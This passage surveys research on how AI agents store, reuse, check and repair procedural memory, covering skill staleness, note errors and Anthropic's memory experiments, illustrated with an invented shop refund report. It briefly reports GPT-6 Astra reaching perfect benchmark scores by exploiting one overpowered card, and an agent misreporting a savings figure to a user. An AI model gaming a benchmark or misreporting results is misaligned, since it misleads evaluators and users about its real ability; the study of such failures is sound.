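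Newer models have changed the result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, describes a better measure of learning, which subtracts the best score in a two-game run, where the agent has to do well immediately, from the best score in the last two games of a long run. In July, this difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more.

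These gains should be treated with some caution. Epoch AI found that changing when the harness shortens the agent's history could by itself change a score by 1 to 3 objectives. Outside auditors noted that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of what the benchmark should measure.

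A high score is also different from a large gain. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarizes recent reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. An agent can gain a great deal from noticing one such trick, but that is weak evidence that it improves steadily with practice.

### When the kind of task changes

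*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* examines what happens to an agent's old abilities when it moves on to new kinds of task. It compares three methods, each of which can change more of the agent than the one before. ReasoningBank only adds lessons to its store, GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's main instructions, and Meta-Harness can edit those instructions, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent. In this study, GEPA improved performance on its current tasks but reduced it on the others.

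Lenton and colleagues also looked for forgetting and found no measurable amount. With four users, their trained model saved 0.55 on the half of the rules it had met most recently and 0.47 on the half it had gone longest without, a difference that chance could explain. The training went back over all the earlier games each time. The program library keeps a separate program for each rule, so a new rule can't overwrite an old one. GEPA uses a single section of instructions for every kind of task, so an edit that helps with one can hurt another. For the shop, this favours a separate refund entry over a growing page of general advice.

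### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how closely a new task matches an old one. In the web study, the task and the website were identical, so the agent could repeat a single stored click. In the puzzles, only the rule was the same, so the agent could reuse a stored program but not a stored answer. In the board game, the agent needed judgement that is hard to write as a procedure.

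Tasks that seem to need the same skill may be less alike than they look. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 382 workplace tasks from six professions. A skill for handling PDF files, revised using project managers' tasks, raised scores on other project managers' tasks by 11.7 points, and the same process raised data scientists' scores by 6.2 points. But when the researchers swapped the two skills, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries and data scientists wanted data they could process, so advice that suited one group misled the other.

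What an agent learns from also matters. Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise skills using either a narrow or a more diverse set of past runs. With the narrow set, a system called EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from and lost 2.7 on new ones, while Hermes gained 3.6 and lost 1.4. With the diverse set, Hermes gained 18.0 points on new tasks, but EvoSkill still lost 3.9, so variety helped some systems and not others.

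Stronger models were better at keeping useful entries. With expert guidance, GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.28 and 0.35 on familiar puzzles at its low reasoning setting, and between 0.62 and 0.72 at its high one. In Guan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o built up a larger collection of skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. When the skills were written by someone else, the smaller model gained more in a simple test by Belikova and colleagues with one model call per task. These ready-made skills raised the success rate of the small Gemma 4 E4B by 4.6 points and that of GPT 5.4 by 2.5. Stronger models also have less to gain from memory because they waste less effort. A perfect memory could have saved GPT-6 Luna at most 50.8% of the budget at the low setting and 26.5% at the high one.

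Here too, the measured saving depends on the comparison. On familiar puzzles, Qwen with expert guidance and stored files used 71.8% of the budget. A wiped copy with the same guidance used 73.8%, so the stored files saved only about 3%. Compared with a wiped copy without the guidance, which used 84.2%, the saving was about 15%, but that figure includes the effect of the guidance. Bi and colleagues compared their memory only with no memory, so their study doesn't show whether a plain record of the earlier runs would have saved as many steps.

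The familiar puzzles are the closest of these tasks to the refund report, which applies the same rule to new data and has one right answer. The owner shouldn't assume the agent will save something useful by itself. A better instruction would be to save the refund function in a named folder, check it against past months, and look in that folder first whenever someone asks about refunds.

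## When a stored procedure goes out of date

A refund procedure that passed every test in April can fail in September if the shop's site has changed. An entry is stale if it was correct when it was stored but no longer fits its environment. Some stale entries stop with an error, while others keep running and give wrong answers.

### Loud and silent failures

Suppose the shop owner has shortened the invented `refund_total` function. It now filters the orders by status, clicks an Export button and adds up the amounts in the downloaded file. It no longer sets the dates, because the site shows the previous calendar month by default.

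If a redesign moves the Export button, the function can't find it and stops. The agent sees the error and can follow the written procedure instead, or tell the owner.

Now suppose the site's default changes to the last 30 days, ending yesterday. The function still runs and returns a total. On 1 May, those 30 days are all of April, so the total is right. On 1 June, they run from 2 May to 31 May, so the total silently leaves out 1 May. A test run on 1 May would not catch this error. Checking that the file contains as many amounts as there are matching orders would not catch it either, because the site uses the same wrong dates for both.

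In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) recorded both kinds of failure in Magento, a system for running online shops. One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the old version of the site, the agent opened the order list and gave the correct total in five steps. On the new version, it gave an out-of-date figure after one step, without finding the new order page. In another task, the researchers changed a page's code so that a status filter became a table header. The agent kept trying to select a value and got the same error each time until it ran out of steps.

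The researchers also counted tasks that the agent had solved before a change but failed afterwards. When the site moved to a new version, 7 of the 13 failed runs ended before the step limit, typically on a wrong page or with an old answer. When the researchers altered the page code or added pop-ups, 35 of the 39 failed runs continued until the limit. A builder who watches only for errors and unusually long runs could therefore miss many of the failures that a new version causes.

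### Old skills on changed websites

SkillShift-Bench contains 355 tasks on Magento, GitLab (a site for managing software projects) and WordPress (a system for publishing websites). Agents learn skills on one form of the site and then use them after three kinds of change:

- **A new version or theme.** Menus, pages and controls move. GitLab goes from version 12.0 to 16.0, Magento goes from 1.9 to 2.4, and WordPress gets a different theme.
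- **Altered page code and styling.** Buttons look different, and the hidden labels that agents use to find them change or disappear.
- **Pop-ups.** A full-screen window blocks every click until the agent closes it. It appears once per task.

The task, the data and the correct answer stay the same. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that the task could still be solved under every combination of changes. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction, SkillWeaver and WALT, which turns a website's own functions into tools. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three models.

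| System | Old site | New site | New site with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.07% | 41.28% | 16.90% |
| Agent Skill Induction | 53.65% | 41.84% | 15.79% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.13% | 17.80% | 9.71% |
| WALT | 46.82% | 41.17% | 19.09% |

The next table combines the old and new sites to show the effect of the other two changes. The last column leaves out Agent Workflow Memory, whose entries are text that the agent reads rather than code it calls.

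| Further change | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Skill calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.97% | 8.49 | 9.83% |
| Altered page code and styling | 35.23% | 9.38 | 16.70% |
| Pop-ups | 18.69% | 11.99 | 27.60% |

All four systems use learned skills. Chen and colleagues didn't run an agent without skills under the same changes, so their study can't show how much of each drop comes from stale skills.

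Much of the drop in success when a website changes probably doesn't come from outdated functions. Agent Skill Induction, which writes functions from successful runs, called them only about 10 times per 100 tasks on the new site, and about 14% of those calls failed. With pop-ups, it called them 5 times per 100 tasks but solved 38 fewer tasks per 100 than on the old site, so failed calls can't explain a drop of that size. The new site may be harder for any agent, and a pop-up blocks an ordinary click just as it blocks one inside a function.

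Learning the skills again on the new site didn't help with these further changes. On Magento with pop-ups, Agent Skill Induction solved 14.9% of the tasks with a freshly learned library and 16.7% with the old one. With altered page code, it solved 35.1% with the fresh library and 36.8% with the old one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't include the new site without further changes, where fresh skills should help most.

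A cleaner test compares old and new entries on the same version of a website. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) did this with GitLab. Several systems learned on version 15.7, then used their stored entries, without updating them, on versions 16.11 and 18.9. The paper compares these results with what the same systems scored after learning afresh on the newer versions. Earlier memory systems scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with their old entries. The SKILL.nb system, which can switch a step from code to written instructions during a run, scored 1.7 points lower on version 16.11 and 0.6 points higher on 18.9.

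This is better evidence that age itself does harm, because both sets of entries were used on the same site. But it covers only one application, and it compares old entries with fresh ones, not with having no entries.

### When an old entry is worse than none

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (November 2026) reports that a stale library can do worse than an empty one. Skills that had once helped later lowered success by more than 10 points, or made the work cost nearly 40% more than it did with no skill.

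Outdated facts in memory can do similar damage. In an August 2026 study, an agent with append-only memory, which adds new facts without removing old ones, scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. This is a reason to replace the old instruction about dates in the refund report example instead of adding a correction below it.

Long experience can make an agent slower to adapt. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with valid experience from earlier tasks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When that experience was out of date, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task of the same kind, 33% after three and 26% after ten. According to the paper, the more an agent has used a tool, the more it relies on its experience of that tool, so an agent that has produced ten correct refund reports may be less likely to question the eleventh.

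Out-of-date experience lowered the success rate however it was stored, but it did the most harm when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Success fell by 53 percentage points in that case, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had a memory file, a few retrieved notes, or a script with notes. These drops must be relative to agents with valid experience, because agents with no experience solved only 3% to 10% of these tasks.

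Results on live websites are more mixed. *EconSkills* (2026) ran 100 pairs of related tasks on sites that publish economic data, three times with and without a skill for that kind of task. The skill raised average success on 27 pairs, lowered it on 12, and made no difference on 29. The agent never succeeded on the other 32.

Some agents couldn't follow the recorded route because a page had been redesigned. Others reached the right page but read the wrong unit, date or data series. In some runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on a wrong page long after progress had stopped. The 12 bad results therefore involve skills that were a poor match from the start as well as stale ones.

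### Writing down what the entry assumes

To catch problems before a stored procedure fails, the builder records the conditions it depends on and checks them before use. If a condition no longer holds, the builder finds the affected part, repairs it and tests the procedure again, retiring the procedure if the repair fails. In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that few systems checked for such changes before a procedure failed.

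In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a skill's recorded assumptions "environment contracts". Their program, SkillGuard, searches a skill for things that could change, such as web addresses, version numbers, settings and login methods. For each one, it stores the type, the value, the passage it comes from and whether the skill depends on it. SkillGuard checks only operational values, which are those the skill depends on, such as a version number in a line that installs software. It treats the same number in a comment as incidental. With one model, a typical skill produced 22 records.

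For the shortened refund function, an invented list might look like this:

```
ASSUMPTIONS (last checked 1 May)
- The Orders page has an "Export" button.
- The status filter includes "Refunded".
- The list shows the previous calendar month by default.
- The "Amount" column holds the amount refunded.
```

Listing a procedure's assumptions can show its owner which ones to remove. The earlier version of the function set both dates itself, so a new default would not have affected it. Setting them takes two more lines of code, which is less work than checking the default every month.

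Recording where each instruction came from also helps. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) builds skills from software repositories, the folders that hold a program's code and documentation. While writing a skill, the agent logs the file and function behind each claim, so when that file changes, a maintainer can look up which instructions depended on it. The March trace could be used the same way for the refund report, since it shows the page where the agent found each control.

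### Checking the assumptions before use

Separating operational values from incidental ones prevents false alarms. Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 599 cases in which nothing relevant had changed, although many contained new wording or new values. It raised no false alarms. Checks of every address and version number gave false alarms 40% of the time.

However, SkillGuard misses many real changes. When the researchers gave it a list of known changes, it found 76% of them with the best model and 24% with the worst. They then ran it without such a list on 49 real skills, 22 of which they had already labelled as stale themselves. It found 12 of the 22. It also flagged two skills they had labelled as up to date, and when they rechecked, they decided both were stale.

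SkillGuard is best at detecting changes that are easy to see. With one model, it caught every changed web address and version number, but only 60% to 67% of outdated commands and changes to settings or data formats. It also relies on public sources, such as package registries and responses from web addresses. It would probably miss a new default date range on the shop's admin site, because the site isn't public and the change is to a setting.

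Checks during the run can cover private sites. El Hattami and colleagues store each workflow as a notebook of steps. Each step has a purpose, written instructions and, where the evidence supports it, code. It can also have two gates, conditions the software tests before and after the step. If a gate fails, the agent follows the written instructions for that step and can return to code for later ones. In the refund function, a gate after the filtering step could compare the dates shown on the page with the first and last day of the month. A gate detects only the problems its writer thought to test for, so the list of assumptions is a good source of gates.

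Chen and colleagues tried a more general check. Before each action, the agent proposes two candidates. Software checks whether each candidate's target is on the page, visible and enabled, and a model then chooses between them. With the same library from Agent Skill Induction, this raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain was on the old site with pop-ups, from 26.7% to 33.2%. The method helps with obvious failures, but a visible, clickable button can still export the wrong dates.

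The most thorough check is to run the entry on a case with a known answer. Fan and colleagues simulated this for comparison and treat it as an upper limit on detection, because it needs an environment in which the whole skill can run. The shop has such an environment. If `refund_total` takes the year and month as parameters again, the owner can have it total March before each new report and compare the result with the accountant's figure. At the invented price of 20 cents a run, the check raises the cost of each report to 40 cents, compared with $1 for an ordinary run.

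### Finding the affected part

Agents have trouble finding the instructions that no longer apply, even when they are told exactly what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* tested this with 105 software releases from 57 repositories. Each agent received the skills for the old release and the official record of every change in the code, and had to remove or revise the outdated lines and leave the rest alone. The median set of skills had 92 outdated lines.

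The benchmark scores each agent on its recall, the share of outdated lines it changed, and its precision, the share of its changes that were to outdated lines. It combines them as

F₁ = 2 × (outdated lines changed) / (all outdated lines + all lines changed).

Suppose four lines of the refund procedure are outdated, and an agent changes six lines, including three of the outdated ones. Its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/6, so F₁ = 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 60%.

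Six leading models scored between 29.9% and 69.7%. Some missed whole files that needed changes. Others edited widely, which caught more outdated lines but also changed more lines that should have stayed the same. On the 20 hardest releases, telling agents which files to edit improved their scores, but they still made many mistakes within those files.

These figures don't measure how often a release makes a skill stale, because the researchers selected releases that did. The scoring also penalizes an agent for improving a line that the official changes didn't affect. But the agents were given a list of changes, and nobody sends the shop owner one for the admin site. The owner would first have to work out what changed, perhaps by comparing the current pages with the March trace.

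One change can affect several parts of an entry. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that renames an input and changes its unit. The maintainer has to update the call, the conversion of the amount and any examples that use the old unit. The paper's system stores links between such parts, so that editing one triggers a check of the others. If the shop's site began to export amounts in cents, the refund function would need a new conversion, and the written procedure would need the same correction. The system follows only the links that someone has declared.

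### Repairing only what broke

A model repairs a stale skill much more reliably when it is told what changed. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, its repair succeeded 10% of the time. Adding a plain description of the change raised this to 60%. Giving the model the failed contract, which also identifies the passage to edit, raised it to 78%. Three rounds of self-correction reached 80% but used about 18,000 tokens per skill instead of 10,000. The differences among the last three methods could be due to chance, so a plain description may help nearly as much as a formal contract.

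In these success rates, most repairs counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which doesn't prove that the skill works. The method also did badly when a change affected how the agent interacts with a service. It repaired none of the three skills whose login method had changed.

The rest of the entry should stay as it is, because Guo and colleagues found that even a single untested rewrite of an expert's skill made agents less successful.

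Small edits can also use fewer tokens than full rewrites. Yuan and colleagues tested systems for updating a set of stored skills over four sequences of 16 changes. One system rewrote everything after each change and used 958,833 tokens. Another edited only the affected parts and used 42,225, about 96% fewer. The second system also restored saved versions directly when a change was reversed and followed fixed rules for correcting errors, so the small edits account for only part of the reduction.

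A separate test compared two formats for small edits. In one, the model had to label each edit as a change to a fact, a tool, a working condition or a policy. With Qwen3.7-Plus, 63 of 64 versions passed the first check with labels, compared with 44 without. With GLM-5.2, the numbers were 55 and 49. After automatic correction, all 64 passed in every case, so the labels reduced the number of corrections but didn't change the final result. Part of their benefit came from the model producing fewer edits that the software couldn't read.

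### Testing the repair and the old abilities

A repair can fix one job and break another. LifecycleSkillBench, the benchmark in *Agent Skills Under Change*, therefore pairs every change with affected tasks, which need a new procedure, and protected tasks, which should work as before. An update succeeds only if

J = R × K × B × X = 1.

An update to a stored procedure succeeds only if all the affected tasks work again, all the protected tasks still work, and the agent follows every rule that applies and produces the required output. Keeping the old version counts as a failure if the affected task still doesn't work.

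After repairing the Export button, the shop owner would test the monthly refund total as the affected task. A count of cancelled orders would be a good protected task because it uses the same filter.

In one of the sequences of 16 changes, the system that rewrote everything introduced an untested error at step 8, which remained in every version through step 15. The error also got into a saved copy the system kept for undoing changes. Of the 64 versions in total, 56 were correct, and this error caused all eight bad ones. The owner should save a copy only after it has passed its tests, and keep at least one older copy that also passed.

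Few studies test whether agents do tasks better after their stored skills are updated. SkillGuard's repair test checks whether new values appear in the text. Repo2Skill-Evo counts edited lines and uses a model as a second judge of quality. Yuan and colleagues have written specifications for 385 changes but have run only 19 of them as working test conditions. They compare update methods by checking the stored skills, not the finished tasks. In one task they examined more closely, the agent made the right changes to a database but then told the user the wrong amount of savings.

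El Hattami and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured completed web tasks. In their main test, SKILL.nb solved 53.7% of tasks on the first attempt. When it reran the solved tasks three more times, it kept solving 91.7% of them, 15.5 percentage points more than the next-best system. Repairs recovered 72.9% of the later failures. In 4.2% of cases, repairs broke something that had worked, compared with 15% to 17% for the other systems with stored memory. These repeated runs test reliability more than staleness. Of their tests, only the GitLab comparison involved a real change of version.

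Reasonable evidence supports recording assumptions and falling back to written instructions when a check fails. Weaker evidence suggests that an agent can find and repair stale entries without help.

### Retiring an entry that keeps breaking

Some entries need so many repairs that they aren't worth keeping. SKILL.nb deals with these in two stages. If one step has needed too many repairs, the system removes its code and leaves the written instructions. If the whole workflow has become expensive to maintain, the system considers retiring it. It measures the expense as

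ρ = (1/n) Σ min(1, cᵢ / c_ref),

where n is the number of steps, cᵢ is the number of tokens spent on repairs to step i, and c_ref is the cost of the most expensive single repair in past records. Suppose the refund workflow has five steps and c_ref is 10,000 tokens. Repairs to the export step have used 15,000 tokens, which counts as 1, and repairs to the filter step have used 5,000, which counts as 0.5. The other steps have needed none, so ρ = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3.

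The cap at 1 prevents one troublesome step from disqualifying an otherwise sound workflow. The system sets the limit for ρ from past records and reviews any workflow whose ρ crosses it before changing it. A retired workflow no longer appears in searches, but the system keeps it in case someone wants to restore it.

An entry can also become unnecessary because models have improved. *Beyond Gain* (2026) argues for retiring a skill once the model can do the job without it. To decide this, the builder has to look at the success rate without the skill, separately for each model that uses it. The difference between the success rates with and without the skill isn't enough, because a difference of zero can mean either that the model now succeeds alone or that it fails even with the skill. On SkillsBench, retiring skills by this rule caused no detectable drop in performance.

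The owner of the refund function can compare what it saves with what its repairs cost. At the invented saving of $0.40 per report, the function saves $1.20 every three months. If the site changes once in that time and each repair costs $1.50 including testing, the owner loses 30 cents per quarter by keeping the function. The written procedure would then be the better entry, since the agent can often find a moved button by itself.

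## When a stored procedure was wrong from the start

Some entries were wrong when the agent wrote them. Checking whether the site has changed won't reveal these errors, so the agent may follow a bad instruction for months. Testing an entry before saving it catches some of these mistakes, but agents often save notes in the middle of a job without testing them.

The invented refund report shows three ways a stored procedure can be wrong from the start. In the first, a judge mistakes a failed run for a success. If the agent adds up only the first page of results in March and the judge accepts the total, the procedure stored from that run will leave out the other pages too.

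A stored procedure can be wrong from the start because the agent saved a guess as a fact. Suppose the agent sees that a month's sales report leaves out refunds, guesses that they appear in the next month's report, and saves that as a rule. A later run asked for February's refunds might look for them in March's report.

In the third, the agent turns one case into a general rule. March has 31 days, so the agent writes "set the last date to 31". For April, the site might reject that date, or read it as 1 May and count an extra day of refunds.

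### A guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS"

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports a case of a guess stored as a fact. The agents played the benchmark's 25 public games, which come with no instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what each action does. Every game has several levels, and a new level can change the layout, the objects and the way to win.

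The first agent kept its memory as text and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this inference under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and relied on it from then on. The paper doesn't say whether the inference was wrong, but the heading made it look like a tested rule, so the agent had no reason to check it later.

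In later runs, agents kept most of their memory as Python scripts, and the harness logged every action and the board that followed. An agent can run a rule written as code on a logged board and compare the predicted result with the real one. If they differ, the rule needs revising. These checks took tokens and time but didn't lower the agent's score, because the benchmark counts only actions in the game.

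Agents using Claude Opus 5 cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels. An agent using Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and agents using a small Qwen model cleared 34 to 42. The study has no controlled comparison with the text-based agent, so it doesn't show how much of this success came from keeping rules as code.

Checking a rule against the log also can't reveal that it will fail on the next level. In one game, the horizontal controls are mirrored, and the correct direction reverses on level 5 and again on level 6. The old direction was correct on level 4, so the log supports it, and all three Opus 5 agents carried it into level 5. One agent then changed the stored value, carried the new value into level 6 and was wrong again. The other two made the direction a parameter that they had to set for each level. On level 6, they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The same repair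 would replace "31" with {last-day} in the refund procedure.

The agents rarely called an old script on a new level. Only 33 of the 630 calls from one script to another were to a script from an earlier level, and agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a level change. When they rewrote a script, they tended to keep the game's general rules and drop details of the old level. They could discard so much because the evidence was still in the log.

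The agents also kept text notes, to which they added corrections without deleting the mistakes. In one game, the notes first described the player as two cells wide or long, then, in a "correction", as one cell, and 80 actions later as two again. Both versions stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, and neither was marked as withdrawn. These agents could check the log to see which was right, but an agent with only the notes would have had to guess.

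### How copied mistakes multiply

A wrong entry does more damage when the agent learns from runs that used it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. For each task, the agent saw one to four similar past runs as examples.

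The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output was correct, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the new run adds a second bad example to the library.

The researchers compared four rules for adding runs to a small starting library. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

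| Runs added to the library | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to the library was worse than adding none, although the difference was tiny on network attacks. Adding only the runs a model approved helped a great deal with hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its starting library. The paper calls the strictest rule "human evaluation", but Xiong and colleagues simulated it with the correct answers, and real reviewers would make some mistakes.

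To isolate the effect of copied errors, the researchers repeated the driving tests with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind the error-free version as the runs continued. With the strict rule, it started behind but gradually caught up.

A simple calculation shows how errors can build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong by itself and copies the error 80% of the time when it retrieves a wrong run. Each task retrieves one stored run at random, and the agent saves every new run. The error rate e eventually settles where

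e = 0.8e + 0.1(1 − e),

which gives e = 1/3. The library has more than tripled the error rate. If a check keeps out 70% of the wrong runs and lets in all the correct ones, the error rate settles at 13%. Even an imperfect check can prevent most of the build-up, provided it doesn't share the agent's blind spots.

### Deleting entries by their results

A mistake that gets past the first check may show up in the results of later runs. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes an entry after more than n uses if

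(1/f) Σ Φₘ ≤ β,

where f is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, Φₘ is the score of the task on its m-th use, and β is the lowest acceptable average.

Deleting stored examples based on their scores raised accuracy when the scores came from known answers, from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model supplied the scores, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks. The model probably scored some runs incorrectly, which caused useful examples to be deleted.

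A second rule deleted entries the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. It shrank the libraries by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Using both rules with known answers gave the hospital agent its best result, 42.9%, with 248 entries instead of 1,012. The published formula deletes an entry only if it fails both rules, but the paper's description and library sizes fit a method that deletes an entry if it fails either one.

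Neither rule suits the refund report well. Deleting rarely used entries could remove its procedure between reports, as Hermes Agent's curator could. Waiting for five uses would allow five months of wrong totals, and checking one month against the accountant's figure would be much quicker. An entry can also get a low score because of another entry's mistake, as with MemCryst's skill ratings, because all four examples the hospital agent saw for a task got the same score.

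### Details lost through rewriting

An entry can also start out correct and become wrong as a model rewrites it. Lenton and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that memory that a model keeps rewriting helps at first and then gets worse. Repeated rewriting without feedback similarly damaged skills written by experts.

A stored procedure can be wrong from the start because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what later tasks will require (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026, *Your Agents Are Aging Too*). A summary may drop an exact amount or a setting that seemed unimportant, and each further rewrite can lose more. The agent may still give a fluent answer without the missing value.

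The AgingBench benchmark tests ten memory systems and six models over 50 to 200 sessions. In some runs, it also switches the model that maintains the memory partway through. After the switch, memories that the model rewrote lost facts they had previously kept, while systems that searched stored records hardly changed.

The benchmark also includes a way to find where a fact was lost. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly from its own memory. It answers 60% correctly when given the right stored items, so that it doesn't have to search, and 90% when given the original passages. Search then accounts for 10 points of the loss, storage for 30, and the model's use of the information it is given for the last 10. Better search would help this agent only a little, because most of the missing facts were never stored or have since been lost from memory.

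### Anthropic's four layers of memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments with Claude on writing and correcting memories. Two other sources give the figures: an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), and a Korean summary by 박, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

Anthropic counts only knowledge that comes from experience and lasts from one session to the next. That leaves out changes to the model's weights, learning within a conversation, and summaries that let a long conversation continue. It divides the rest into four layers:

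| Layer | Contents | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and observations | Searches or rereads it to check what happened |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent chose to keep | Opens the relevant files |
| Organized knowledge, such as a wiki | Pages on each subject, with links between them | Follows links to what it needs |
| Preloaded text | A short selection of important information | Receives it at the start of every session |

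The upper layers are quicker to use, but a mistake there spreads further because the preloaded text goes into every session. A wrong note does harm only when the agent opens it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, and these lines act as an index to the rest.

### Guesses and tested rules

One experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude answered each question in a new session, learned the correct answer and could then write a note. Only the folder of notes carried over between sessions. To learn well from a mistake, Claude had to suggest a cause, test it and save the result as a rule.

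Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after the first of these. Its folder filled with scattered files of untested guesses, which it often didn't read. Prompting it to read its notes before answering and to test its guesses nearly doubled its score. The prompt changed both habits at once, so the result doesn't show how much each had lowered the score.

Newer models handled this better. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after seeing the correct one, and read its notes first in nine out of ten sessions without a reminder. Opus 5 was the first to finish the whole process. Most of its entries included a rule, how it knew the rule was right, earlier answers, and warnings. Its average score rose from 0.564 without memory to about 0.82 with memory. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644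 to 0.833.

Strict instructions about what to save could make memory less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Telling them only that they had a memory folder worked well.

A second experiment compared notes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players explore a map and collect badges. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and had written 413 files in 225 folders, including a file for each battle and each item it picked up. Many of the notes were soon out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had four badges and nine files in two folders, plus one main file. It saved plans and rules but left out facts shown on the screen, such as how much money it had.

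Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so the badges don't measure the value of short notes. Not all of its notes were well supported, either. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is very weak evidence for the rule.

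### Correcting notes between sessions

Anthropic uses "dreaming" to mean reviewing old transcripts and notes while the agent isn't working on a task. The idea builds on "sleep-time compute", a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley to use idle time to reorganize information. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), the review can correct notes, build a wiki, choose what to preload, organize memory around a goal and fill gaps left by several sessions.

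The clearest example of a correction comes from the *Pokémon* experiment. To reach the next city, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon from west to east. A one-way ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed the building east of the mountain, so it concluded that it had already crossed, walked away and fell off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude blamed the fall on walking too far west and kept the false note.

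Anthropic then ran the review on that memory folder. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the error and corrected the note. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. When it used the original notes instead, it fell off the ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached that city. This is a single case, but both attempts used the same folder, so it shows how one false note can waste a lot of work.

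The review worked because the transcripts contained the evidence. It could reveal a misread menu in the refund trace the same way, but it could reveal that the accountant counts refunds by a different date only if someone had mentioned this in a session.

Other experiments used the reviews to build a wiki. Anthropic took about 350,000 files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents worked through them in up to 128 sessions, writing pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and scored the answers against a list of criteria. With the wiki alone, answers met 13% of the criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. Answers met 53% with search alone and 61% with both search and the finished wiki.

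The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when Claude used it with search. But building it took 128 sessions. If each session used a million tokens, an invented figure, Claude would have to answer 6,400 questions with the wiki to make up for the tokens spent building it. The wiki might still be worth building for the better answers, although 25 questions are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

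The wiki's benefit depended on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which required several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. When most answers were in a single file, the wiki had no clear advantage. In another case, the wiki grew to 203 KB, which was larger than the ten documents it described (115 KB).

Reviews can introduce errors too. In a task about company contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude examined the failures and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms exactly. Coverage improved, but a fair test of the new instructions would need contracts that Claude hadn't used to develop them.

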